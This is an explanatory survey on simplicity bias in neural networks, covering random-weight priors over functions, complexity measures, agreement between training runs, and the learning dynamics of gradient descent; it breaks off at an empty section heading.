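# Simplicity bias in neural networks and whether separate training runs learn similar functions

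## What would it mean for two training runs to learn the same simple function?

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a neural network, or of the procedure that trains it, to favour functions with short descriptions or low complexity among those that fit the data. Machine-learning researchers invoke it mainly to explain why very large networks predict well on new data. If training favours simple functions, and only a few simple functions fit the data, then a network trained twice from different random starting points should behave in much the same way both times. Whether it does depends on how "simple" and "the same" are defined, and neither term has one settled definition.

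A neural network is a function. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, passes it through layers of multiplication, addition and simple non-linear steps, and returns an output, such as a score for each of ten labels. Its adjustable numbers are called weights, or parameters, and changing them changes the function. Training sets the weights by gradient descent, which starts with random weights and measures the network's error on a set of labelled examples. It then calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the error, moves each weight a short step that way, and repeats the process many thousands of times. Engineers mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random batch of the data. A training run is one complete training of a network. A number called the seed determines the run's random choices, mainly the starting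 weights and the order of the data, so two runs that differ only in their seeds share everything an engineer would normally specify.

Training error is the share of training examples that the trained network mislabels. Test error is the same share on examples not used in training. Most modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more parameters than they need to fit their training set exactly. Training can then find an interpolating solution, a setting of the parameters that fits every training example.

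### Why a perfect fit settles so little

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why statisticians used to read a perfect fit as a bad sign. Classical theory bounds the gap between training error and test error by the capacity of the model class, which is roughly the ability of its functions, taken together, to fit any labels. Low capacity guarantees a small gap, but there is no such guarantee for a class that can fit anything, because it can fit the labels well whether or not they have a pattern.

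Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They then trained the same networks again with every training label replaced by a random one. One of the networks was a small version of Inception, an image-recognition architecture, with 1,649,402 parameters. On the true labels, with the usual safeguards against overfitting switched off, it fitted 100% of the training images and labelled 85.75% of the test images correctly. On the random labels it again fitted 100% of the training images, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing would give. Fitting the random labels took only a little longer than fitting the true ones and required no change to the training settings.

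Gradient descent is not confined to a small, well-behaved part of what the architecture can express, since the same procedure also fit random labels. Random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights do not explain much of the test accuracy either. Using both raised Inception's from 85.75% to 89.05%, a useful gain but a small part of the distance from chance. Networks that fit the training data perfectly can also differ greatly in test accuracy. A plain network with three layers of 512 units also fit every true training label, but it got only 52.39% of the test images right.

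Many different functions can fit the same training data perfectly. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on yes/no functions of seven bits. There are 128 possible inputs, and so 2^128 possible functions, about 3 × 10^38. They define the function a network has learned as the list of labels it gives on a fixed set of inputs, whatever its weights. If a network is trained on the correct labels for 64 of the inputs, the labels for the other 64 can still take any values, so 2^64 functions, about 2 × 10^19, fit the training data perfectly. A learner that picked one of these at random would do no better than chance on the remaining inputs, so one that regularly does better must favor some of these functions over others.

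The usual explanation for low test error is that networks are biased toward simple functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorem concerns simple classes of functions, and that they know of no comparable theorem linking the simplicity of a single function to low test error. A bias toward simplicity helps when the data contain simple patterns, which is an assumption about the data. Mingard and colleagues agree that their explanation needs structured data as well as the bias. The objection matters less for agreement between runs, because two runs could learn the same simple function even if that function is wrong.

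### Yardsticks of simplicity

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, complained that the notion of a "simple" model remained vague. They made it precise for their own data by counting the straight pieces in the boundary that a classifier draws between two classes. Other researchers use other measures:

- Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the function's table of outputs. No algorithm can compute it in general.
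- Lempel-Ziv complexity is a computable stand-in. One writes the outputs as a string of zeros and ones, in a fixed order, and measures how far a compression method that exploits repeated stretches can shorten it. Mingard and colleagues apply it to their 128-bit strings.
- Sensitivity is how much, or how often, the output changes when the input changes slightly.
- Frequency content comes from splitting a function into waves, as one splits a sound into pitches. A simple function consists mostly of slow waves.
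- Rank is the number of independent directions in a matrix, either of weights or of internal activity. A low-rank network squeezes its inputs into few dimensions.
- Description length, in its two-part form, is the number of bits needed to state a model plus the number needed to encode the data with the model's help.

These measures can rank the same two functions in opposite orders. For example, the parity function on 20 bits returns 1 when the number of ones in the input is odd. A one-line program computes it, so its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. But flipping any bit always changes the output, so parity has the highest possible sensitivity, and it also has the highest possible frequency. A second function returns 0 on all of the roughly one million 20-bit inputs except 100 picked at random. Its output rarely changes when a bit flips, but a program for it has to list the exceptions, which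 takes more than a thousand bits.

Even a single measure of simplicity is partly arbitrary. Description length depends on the encoding, and as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, one can always replace an encoding that gives a function a short description with one that gives it a long description. With Kolmogorov complexity, changing the programming language shifts every score by at most a fixed number of bits, which is negligible for very large objects but can matter a good deal for a table of 128 outputs. Counting parameters doesn't solve the problem, because the family of curves sin(αx) has only one parameter, α, but infinite capacity.

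The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as a compressor that picks the model p with the smallest value of

L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits it takes to state the model, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of bits per label that the model wastes by comparison with the true probabilities. Suppose that a rule based on colour costs 100 bits and wastes 0.3 bits per label, while a rule based on shape costs 1,100 bits and wastes 0.1. The totals are equal at 5,000 examples. Below that the colour rule gives the shorter description, and above it the shape rule does. On a test set-up built from coloured handwritten digits, Marty and colleagues found that trained networks switched between cues along the same path as the ideal compressor. So a preference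 for simplicity does not pick out one function for a task once and for all, and two runs on different amounts of data could follow the same preference to different answers.

### Four kinds of likeness

Two training runs can be similar in their weights, their internal representations, their outputs on familiar inputs, or their outputs on unfamiliar inputs. Similarity in one of these respects does not guarantee similarity in another.

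Comparing weights is the strictest way to compare two training runs, but it is misleading. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. The parameter-function map, which assigns to each setting of the weights the function the network computes, therefore sends a great many settings to each function, so two runs with very different weights may have learned the same function.

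A representation is the pattern of internal activity that an input produces in some layer. Comparing representations requires deciding which differences to ignore. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of similarity measures, describes six families of transformation that a measure may ignore, from reordering the neurons to rotating or stretching the whole space of activity. Two layers can be identical under a measure that ignores stretching but far apart under a stricter one.

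Answers are easier to compare, because a label means the same thing in both networks. Familiar inputs here are new examples of the kind the network trained on. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that the training data did not contain, or it breaks a regularity in that data. Shah and colleagues give the example of telling white swans from bears. A network that uses only colour and a network that uses shape will agree on nearly every ordinary photograph, but they will disagree on a polar bear, which is white like a swan but shaped like a bear.

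Klabunde and colleagues also explain how these levels constrain each other. If two networks give clearly different answers, their representations must differ in some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. But networks that give the same answers can still have dissimilar representations. Close agreement on one test set also does not establish agreement in general, because the inputs may have been easy, and out-of-distribution inputs tend to amplify differences.

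The most common way to measure how similarly two trained networks answer is the disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which their answers differ. It depends only on the final labels. Where networks output probabilities, the Kullback-Leibler divergence compares those directly. For one input, it is the sum, over all possible answers, of p × log(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the first and second networks give to an answer. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. If one network gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%, both answer "cat", so they don't disagree, but the divergence is about 0.33 bits. Swapping the two networks gives about 0.45 bits, so one has to state which network is the reference.

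A disagreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the networks are. Suppose two yes/no classifiers are each wrong on 5% of inputs. Their disagreement rate can range from 0%, if they err on the same inputs, to 10%, if their errors never overlap. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.95² = 90.25% of inputs and both are wrong on 0.05² = 0.25%. When both are wrong on a yes/no question, they give the same answer, so they agree on 90.5% of inputs and disagree on 9.5%. An observed disagreement rate of 9% would therefore point to nearly independent errors, even though 91% agreement sounds high.

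Equally accurate classifiers can agree on every input or disagree on many. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) proved that the share of cases on which a competing classifier contradicts the best one is at most twice the best one's error rate, plus any extra error tolerated in the competitor. They then searched for the worst case on records used to predict reoffending, and found a linear classifier only 1% less accurate than the best one that contradicted it on more than 17% of people. Because this is a worst case, it doesn't measure how much retrained classifiers typically disagree.

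*Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses a score called error consistency to remove the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The score is the observed agreement about when to be right and wrong, minus the agreement expected from independent classifiers, divided by the maximum possible value of that difference. If the two classifiers with 5% error disagreed on 4% of inputs, the score would be (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret the score for equally accurate classifiers as the probability with which one would have to copy the other's responses, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the observed overlap. The score was also noisy in their simulations, where its 95% interval still spanned about 0.2 with 400 test items.

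### The argument from simplicity to convergence

With these terms in place the argument is short.

1. Among the functions that fit the training data, training favours the simple ones.
2. Few simple functions fit the training data.
3. So separate training runs should arrive at the same function, or at functions that hardly differ.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed a version of this idea for representations. Their "simplicity bias hypothesis" is that deep networks favour simple fits, and that larger models do so more strongly and should therefore converge on a smaller set of solutions.

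A counting argument supports the second premise. There are only about 2^31, or two billion, descriptions of 30 bits or fewer. Each yes/no label in the training set eliminates about half of the functions unrelated to the true rule. After 64 labels, the chance that even one unrelated function with such a short description still fits is about one in eight billion.

Even a strong simplicity bias can send many runs to functions that differ slightly from the true rule. In the seven-bit example, a function that matches the true rule except on one of the 64 inputs outside the training set fits the training data just as well. Describing it takes only about seven extra bits, enough to name the exception. If each extra bit halves a function's probability, each altered function is 128 times less likely than the true rule, but there are 64 of them, so together they are half as likely as the rule. More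 generally, the number of functions roughly doubles with each added bit of complexity, so a bias can favour every simple function over every complex one and still leave a complex outcome likely overall. The strength of the bias in real networks, even before training, has to be measured.

A separate difficulty is that several functions can tie for simplest. In MS-5, a dataset built by Shah and colleagues, each input has 50 coordinates by default, and a rule using any one of them predicts the label perfectly. The 50 rules are equally complex, so a preference for simplicity gives no reason to choose among them, and the choice may depend on the seed. The rules give identical answers on familiar data and differ only on inputs where the coordinates no longer match. Ties can also make runs disagree on familiar data when no available function fits perfectly. Marx and colleagues describe 100 points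 placed at the four corners of a square, with diagonally opposite corners sharing a label. No straight line separates the two classes. Four equally simple lines each classify 75 points correctly, but each fails at a different corner, so any two disagree on 50 points.

Even if runs do agree, simplicity may not be the reason. Huh and colleagues suggest two other causes of convergence in the same paper: fewer solutions work for networks that must solve more tasks, and larger networks are more likely to contain the best solution and so to converge on it. Runs that differ only in seed also share their data and architecture, either of which could lead them to the same function. Runs can also agree simply because they are accurate. Two yes/no classifiers with independent errors disagree on 48% of inputs when each is wrong 40% of the time, but on just under 2% when each is wrong 1% of the time. Agreement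 between networks would therefore have risen as they improved even if training had no preference for simple functions.

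## Are networks biased towards simple functions before training?

A network with random weights already computes some function, so researchers can look for a simplicity bias before training. They study the prior over functions, P(f), which is the probability that the network computes a function f when its weights come from a fixed random distribution. This distribution is usually a bell curve centred on zero, like the one engineers use to set starting weights. To estimate P(f), researchers draw random weights many times, record the label the network gives to every input for each draw, and calculate the share of draws that yield f. This process uses no training data or gradient descent, so any unevenness in P(f) must come from the architecture and the distribution of the weights.

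Networks with random weights produce some functions of seven bits repeatedly. If all such functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of 2^-128, about 3 × 10^-39, and a hundred million draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. A single artificial neuron shows why some functions are more likely than others. Suppose it multiplies two input bits by two random weights, adds the results and outputs 1 if the sum is above zero. If both weights are negative, which has a probability of one quarter, it outputs 0 on every input. If both are positive, which is equally likely, it outputs 1 whenever at least one bit is 1. If the signs differ, the function depends on which weight is positive and which is larger in size, and each of the four possible functions has a probability of one eighth. So "always 0" is twice as likely as "the first bit is 1 and the second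 is not".

The imbalance grows quickly with the number of bits. Mingard and colleagues' *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) recounts a theorem that the number of inputs this kind of neuron labels 1 is equally likely to take any of its possible values. With seven bits there are 128 possible values, from 0 to 127. Only one function labels no input 1, so that function has a probability of 1/128, while the great many functions that label exactly 64 inputs 1 have a combined probability of 1/128.

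Larger networks also have redundancy. If a function needs only a few of the network's neurons, the weights of the others can take almost any value, so many more weight settings produce it than produce a function that needs every neuron. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) connects this redundancy with a large prior for simple functions and an exponentially smaller one for complex functions.

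### A bound from algorithmic information theory

An uneven prior could still favour complicated functions. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argued that it favours simple ones, and that it obeys the bound

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is a computable stand-in for the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the architecture and the complexity measure but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability that a function can have.

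The idea comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs. If a computer runs a program whose bits come from coin tosses, a particular 30-bit program turns up with probability 2^-30, so any output that has a 30-bit program is at least that likely. Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that the probability of an output x is also at most a constant times 2^-K(x), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x. Simple outputs are therefore exponentially more likely than complex ones.

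Levin's theorem concerns universal computers, and a neural network of fixed size is not one. But a weaker upper bound holds for many maps from random inputs to outputs, and a counting argument shows why. At most 1,000 functions can each have a probability of 1/1,000 or more. Given the architecture, one could in principle list these functions and identify any of them with ten bits. Each therefore has a description of about ten bits plus the length of the architecture's description. The bound is informative only if the architecture has a short description compared with the functions it produces and many weight settings produce the same function. Neural networks meet both conditions. The same bound also applies to how RNA sequences fold into shapes.

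The counting argument shows that likely functions must be simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues point out that it does not prove that a map is biased, only that any bias will be towards simple functions. Nor does it guarantee that every simple function is likely, and some are very rare. One example in the 2023 version of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* takes five input bits and outputs 1 exactly when the last two are equal. Its outputs are the pattern 1001 repeated eight times, which compresses well, yet the function never appeared in 10^8 random draws. Networks trained on 16 of the 32 possible inputs generalised poorly on this function and did worse than guessing on parity. With seven bits and 100 of the 128 possible inputs used for training, they generalised well on both, so enough data can overcome a low prior.

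### The first measurements and a proof

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the prior of a network with seven input bits and two hidden layers of 40 neurons. The neurons were rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. In samples of up to 10^10 weight settings, the functions that came up often all had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The probability of a function was close to 1/(88.7 × r), where r is its rank by frequency and 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. This formula gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%. Changing the distribution of the weights barely altered the relationship between probability and rank. Other measures of complexity, such as the size of the shortest logical expression for the function, gave similar results.

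If the formula holds for all 2^128 functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, because 10^10 draws can reveal only the top ten orders of magnitude. The formula implies that two networks with independent random weights nearly always compute different functions. They match about once in 4,800 pairs, compared with once in 3 × 10^38 if all functions were equally likely. The ten most common functions account for more than nine tenths of the predicted matches, so matches depend mainly on functions that sampling can reveal.

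Later the same year, *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2018) proved such a bias for a different measure of simplicity, the number of bits that must be flipped in an input to change its label. The paper studied very wide ReLU networks with random weights that sort strings of n bits into two classes. For a function chosen uniformly at random from all possible functions, the nearest string with the other label is typically one flip away, and flipping bits at random changes the label after two flips on average. For the random networks, the average distance to the nearest such string is at least √(n/(2π ln n)) flips, and the number of random flips needed grows in proportion to n, at about n/3 in simulations. For strings of 1,000 bits, the lower bound is nearly 5 flips, and the number of random flips is about 330.

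This happens because a wide ReLU network gives nearly the same output to similar inputs. Flipping one input bit changes the output, before the network turns it into a label, by at most about 2/√n of its typical size, and in a random direction. If the changes are independent, they add up to about 2√(h/n) after h flips, so it takes roughly n/4 flips to change the label. For the same reason, a random network is exponentially unlikely to compute parity, even though parity has low Kolmogorov complexity. De Palma and colleagues show that random networks are likely to compute functions that are insensitive to bit flips. These functions all have low Kolmogorov complexity.

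### How strong does the bias have to be?

None of this showed that the bias makes trained networks generalise, because ordinary networks all have it and researchers had no good way to remove it and see what happened. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found a way by replacing ReLUs with tanh units, which squash any number into the range from −1 to 1. With tanh units, the bias depends on σ_w, the standard deviation of the random weights. When σ_w is large, each layer amplifies small differences between inputs, and after enough layers similar inputs receive unrelated outputs. Physicists call this the chaotic regime. The 2023 version of the paper proves that with infinite depth and unlimited weights, every function is equally likely under the prior.

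The main experiments used functions of seven bits and networks with ten layers of 40 neurons. Mingard and colleagues drew 10^8 random weight settings for each value of σ_w. At σ_w = 1 the prior closely resembled that of a ReLU network. At σ_w = 8 the bias was weaker, but they estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as under a uniform prior.

That was not enough, because the number of functions grows as 2^K with their complexity K. If each function has a probability proportional to 2^-K, the two factors cancel, and a random network is equally likely to have any level of complexity. If the prior falls even slightly more slowly, a random network is more likely to compute a complex function than a simple one, because there are so many more complex functions. The table compares the two cases, using 2^(-0.9K) as an example of the weaker bias.

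| Complexity K | Number of functions, 2^K | Combined weight if each has 2^-K | Combined weight if each has 2^(-0.9K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 10^6 | 1 | 4 |
| 60 bits | about 10^18 | 1 | 64 |
| 100 bits | about 10^30 | 1 | 1,024 |

Under the weaker bias, any particular 20-bit function is still about 5 × 10^21 times as likely as any particular 100-bit function. But a random draw is 256 times as likely to give some 100-bit function as some 20-bit one. If complexity runs from 0 to 128 bits, about 86% of draws give functions above 100 bits, compared with 22% when the factors cancel exactly.

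Mingard and colleagues measured P(K), the probability that a random network computes some function of complexity K. It was nearly flat at σ_w = 1 but rose steeply towards complex functions at σ_w = 8. A flat P(K) is a weaker bias than always choosing the simplest function, because complex functions remain likely enough that the training data can determine how complex the learned function is.

### From the prior to trained networks

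To test how the prior affects trained networks, Mingard and colleagues chose target functions of varying complexity and trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, with 1,000 random initialisations for each target. They stopped training each network when it first labelled all 64 examples correctly, then tested it on the other 64 inputs. The networks with σ_w = 8 made far more errors than those with σ_w = 1 on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones.

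The runs learned many different functions, even when the simplicity bias was strong (σ_w = 1). In that case, the most common function was typically simpler than the target, because simpler functions can also fit the half of the inputs used for training, and the prior favours them. With σ_w = 8, the learned functions were typically more complex than the target.

Some of the variety came from the data, because each of these runs used its own random selection of 64 training inputs, according to the 2023 version. A repeat with one fixed selection for all 1,000 runs gave a qualitatively similar spread of errors and complexities, so different starting weights and batches were enough to produce variety. These scatter plots do not show how often runs with the same data learn exactly the same function.

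In another experiment, the networks trained on 100 of the 128 inputs for a single target function. Among 10,000 solutions that fit these examples perfectly, those with σ_w = 1 all had complexities below about 70, and those with σ_w = 8 all had complexities above about 70. Mingard and colleagues also discarded every solution above a chosen complexity limit. For σ_w = 1, raising the limit beyond the target's own complexity made little difference to the test error, because the networks seldom learned the more complex functions this allowed. A learner that picks with equal probability among all the functions that fit did steadily worse as the limit rose.

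Bayes' rule connects the prior P(f) with these results. The posterior P(f|S) is the probability of f given that the network fits the training set S. It equals P(f)/P(S) if f fits S and zero otherwise, where P(S) is the probability that a network with random weights fits S. The data therefore only rule out functions that don't fit, and any two functions that do fit keep the relative odds they had before training. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 0.1% chance (0.9^64) of fitting 64 independently drawn examples.

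Mingard and colleagues used this to predict how complex the learned functions would be. For each level of complexity, they multiplied P(K) by the average chance that the five most accurate functions they had found at that level would fit the training set. The predictions were close to the results of actual training at both values of σ_w, for several targets and training-set sizes. This method works only if gradient descent picks functions in roughly the same proportions as random sampling. An earlier comparison of trained and sampled networks supports that assumption to a first approximation.

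### Image classifiers and the referees' objections

Mingard and colleagues then trained networks with layers of 200 neurons on images, using either 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST or 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. Test error again rose with σ_w and depth. In a third experiment, they trained 1,000 networks on the digits with none, a quarter or half of the labels corrupted. Networks with the stronger bias did much better on clean labels, and their advantage shrank as corruption made the target more complex.

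The evidence about the prior is thinner for image data. Nobody can list all the functions on a thousand images, so Mingard and colleagues measured complexity with the critical sample ratio, the share of images that have a differently labelled point close by. Random networks with σ_w = 2 scored much higher than those with σ_w = 1, which fits the explanation. But the estimate rests on 20,000 draws, and they could not calculate the chance that a function of given complexity fits the data. In the 2023 version, they note that nobody had yet compared different complexity measures on image data, as Valle Pérez and others had done for functions of a few bits. The networks were also plain and fully connected, far from the best image classifiers.

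*Nature Communications* published the referees' reports and the replies with the paper, as a *Peer Review File*. One referee called the seven-bit set-up "extremely unrealistic" and found the image results too weak to support the title, and did not change that view after reading the replies. Mingard and colleagues compared their approach to physicists' use of the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a grid of arrows pointing up or down and leaves out almost everything else about real metals. Their small network can express all 2^128 functions and can easily overfit, so it presents the same puzzle as a large one. They also pointed out that calculations for infinitely wide networks had given very similar posteriors.

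They also added an experiment with 128 input bits instead of seven. An ordinary network generalised on simple targets but not on complex ones, and networks with a slightly larger σ_w did not generalise at all. This partly answers the complaint about size, but the experiment tests generalisation, and the direct count of random functions still comes from very small problems. The referee's objection that the title is too broad is therefore still partly valid.

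A more sympathetic referee doubted how much was new, because theorists can already calculate the test error of infinitely wide networks from how well a network's built-in patterns match the target function. Mingard and colleagues replied that such calculations give the size of the error but don't explain why the network and target should match. They argued that explaining this requires considering all the functions that the network could have learned but did not. The referee accepted this and recommended publication. The same *Peer Review File* shows that, at ten layers, P(K) stayed roughly flat for values of σ_w below 1 as well, and departed appreciably from flatness only at about 1.5.

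Sterkenburg (2026) later raised a philosophical objection in *Solomonoff induction*, a chapter on the theory of prediction that grew out of random programs. He calls the match between the prior and a common compression method interesting and possibly significant, but argues that treating this prior as a stand-in for a universal preference for simplicity is not very useful "or even meaningful". Description length depends on the encoding, so any prior counts as a simplicity bias under some encoding. The finding is therefore informative only because the researchers fixed the measure of complexity independently of the network. Several such measures gave similar results on small problems. This leaves a specific bias that suits some kinds of data, and Sterkenburg thinks the useful question is which kinds.

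### Where the bias comes from

*Why AI works* (Fink, 2026) proposes a mechanism for simplicity bias that does not involve weights. Fink stacks layers of logic gates, where each gate computes a random function of all the outputs of the layer below. With two input bits there are 16 possible gates, so a single random gate computes "always true" with probability 1/16, or 6.3%. The probability is 16.6% when a random gate takes its inputs from two other random gates, and 31.2% with two further layers. "Always false" has the same probabilities. Depth can erase distinctions between inputs because, once a layer gives the same outputs for two different inputs, every later layer does too.

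Among non-constant functions, the same process favours those whose outputs are mostly 0 or mostly 1. Fink proves that the probability of reaching a given level of complexity becomes approximately flat as depth grows, much like P(K) at σ_w = 1. But his measure of simplicity is crude because it depends only on the share of ones in the output table, so "copy the first bit" and "exactly one bit is 1" count as equally complex. With enough layers, the network also almost always computes a constant function. In some real networks, such as tanh networks with large weights, depth instead makes functions more complex.

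Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared architectures in *Neural Redshift*. They gave untrained networks random weights, fed them a two-dimensional grid of points, and treated each network's outputs as a grey-scale picture. They measured how much fine detail each picture had in three ways: by the frequencies of the waves that make it up, by the order of the polynomials needed to approximate it, and by how much Lempel-Ziv compression could shrink it. The three measures agreed closely.

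Nearly all random ReLU networks produced smooth, simple pictures, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. Networks with tanh, sine or bell-shaped units produced complex ones as depth and weight size increased. Two common components tended to make the pictures simpler. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activity in each layer to a standard range, removed the effect of large weights. Residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it and add it to the output, kept complexity low at any depth. Gating, where one internal signal multiplies another, raised complexity, while layer width made no difference.

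Teney and colleagues conclude that simplicity bias comes from particular components and is not a general property of neural networks. To show this, they built a network out of sine waves of fixed frequencies, with equal weight on each. With random parameters, its functions look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but it was useless in practice. The effect of σ_w also shows that a legitimate network can lack the bias it needs. The "inbuilt" razor comes from engineers, who have kept the components that work on real data.

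The same components affected what networks learned. In one task, the network had to add up several whole numbers and decide whether the remainder after division by M fell in the lower half of its range. A smaller M makes the answer alternate more rapidly as the sum increases. ReLU networks fit the training data for every M tested but generalised only for the largest. Some networks with other types of unit generalised for every M tested after Teney and colleagues tuned a multiplier inside each layer that raised the complexity of the untrained functions. Some types of unit still failed after tuning, so matching the complexity of the target helped but was not sufficient.

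In another task, each image showed a handwritten digit beside a coloured band, and either one could predict the answer. With small multipliers, the networks relied mostly on the colour, the simpler cue. They recognised the digits best at an intermediate setting. So when two cues fit the training data, the architecture can influence which one a network uses, and separate runs of the same architecture share that influence. Teney and colleagues found a similar pattern in OpenAI's language model GPT-2. Before training, with random weights, it produced fairly repetitive sequences, which became more complex when they replaced its usual units with tanh or sine units.

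Most of these experiments used small networks, and three measures of complexity cannot capture every difference between the functions of different architectures. The experiments do help to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the starting weights. When Teney and colleagues trained a simplicity-biased network starting from weights that computed a complex function, it still did not end with a complex solution. This could be because most nearby weight settings compute simpler functions, or because gradient descent may tend to follow routes that lead to them.

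## How does gradient descent itself favour simple functions?

Gradient descent usually learns the simple parts of a function faster than the complicated parts, so a run that stops once it fits the training data may never learn the complicated ones. When many solutions fit the data perfectly, gradient descent can also lead to one particular kind. Both effects add to the bias that networks have at random initialisation, and both depend on the size of the starting weights and the version of gradient descent.

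### Strong patterns come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the equations that describe learning in a network with no non-linear steps. The network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights to get the activity of a hidden layer, a row of neurons between input and output, then multiplies that activity by a second matrix. It can compute only linear functions, which a single matrix could also compute, but having two matrices makes learning uneven because the gradient for each depends on the current size of the other.

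The network learns the correlations between inputs and outputs. A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, splits these correlations into independent patterns, each with a strength s. In data about living things, the strongest pattern might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one birds from fish. Let a be the size that a pattern has reached in the network, starting from a₀. With very small training steps it grows according to

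τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate, the number that sets the size of each step. The factor (s − a) is the part still to be learned. The factor a makes growth slow at first, since a pattern that is nearly absent from one layer produces hardly any gradient in the other. The pattern therefore stays small for a while, rises steeply and levels off at s. It reaches half its final size at

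t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1).

Suppose that two patterns have strengths 3 and 1 and that both start at 0.001. The logarithm is about 8.0 for the strong pattern, and dividing by 6 gives a learning time of 1.3τ. For the weak one, the logarithm is about 6.9, and dividing by 2 gives 3.5τ. The weak pattern has reached 1.4% of its final size when the strong one is half learned, and 6% when the strong one is 99% complete. Between these two points, the network computes almost exactly a one-pattern function. Larger starting values make the two patterns' learning overlap more. If both start at 0.1, the weak pattern has already reached a quarter of its final size when the strong one is half learned.

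The formula assumes that the input coordinates are uncorrelated and that the two layers start out balanced and aligned with the patterns. In simulations, linear networks that started from small random weights still followed it closely. A network of tanh units trained on the same data did too, though Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the problem.

With a wide enough hidden layer, every pattern eventually reaches full strength, so the simplicity is temporary. The order in which the network learns the patterns affects the final function only if training stops early or the hidden layer is too narrow to hold them all. With N hidden neurons, the only stable end point is the function made up of the N strongest patterns. The other points where the gradient is zero are saddle points, from which the error still falls in some direction. Nearly every starting point therefore leads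 to the same function, unless two patterns tie for Nth place. But the weights can differ, because one matrix can rotate the hidden activity and the other can undo the rotation.

### Learning in steps

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extended this account to other kinds of network. When training starts from small weights, the error often falls in sharp drops separated by long plateaus. On each plateau the network is near a saddle point, where it computes a function that a narrower network of the same kind could also compute.

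These saddle points exist because a wide network can reproduce a narrower one. If a narrow network has zero gradient, replacing one of its neurons with two copies that share its outgoing weight gives a wider network that computes the same function and also has zero gradient. Two neurons with exactly equal weights also receive equal gradients, so they stay equal throughout training and the network keeps behaving like a narrower one. Random weights are never exactly equal, but training from small ones can pass close to these states, bringing one or a few more units into use each time the loss drops.

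A function is "simple" here if it needs few units, and what counts as a unit depends on the architecture. Each extra unit raises the rank in a linear network and adds a kink to the function in a ReLU network. In a convolutional network, the units are small filters that slide over an image. In the attention layers of language models, they are "heads", which work in parallel and combine information from different positions in the text.

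The cause of the staircase also varies. In linear networks it comes from the data, because all the hidden neurons turn towards the strongest pattern together, then towards the next. In a simplified form of attention it comes from the starting weights, because heads with larger weights grow faster. Under the equation dv/dt = v², for example, if one head starts at 0.002 and another at 0.001, the second is still at about 0.002 when the first reaches 1. Different heads could therefore take on the same role in runs with different seeds, but since heads are interchangeable, the networks could still compute the same sequence of functions.

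Zhang and colleagues tested this distinction with simulations. Adding hidden neurons had little effect on the plateaus in linear networks, but adding heads shortened those in attention networks, because more heads leave smaller gaps between their starting sizes. Giving all the patterns in the data equal strength removed every plateau but the first in the linear network, but only shortened them in the attention network. The theory also predicts that the staircase should disappear when the weights start large and random, because they are then too far from the narrow-network states, and in tanh networks, which do not generally move from one saddle to the next even when their weights start small. The full analysis of the dynamics covers two-layer networks, and its extension to deeper ones rests on simulations and conjecture.

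*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes two-layer networks as alternating between a slow phase, in which a dormant neuron lines up with a useful direction, and a fast phase, in which it grows. The paper applies this description to networks learning modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, and shows that they learn the waves that make up the answer one at a time, largest first. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that, for deep ReLU networks with small starting weights, the best direction for leaving the first saddle is close to rank one in the deeper layers. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other, which is a factor of 2 at layer 16.

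### Slow waves, straight lines and averages

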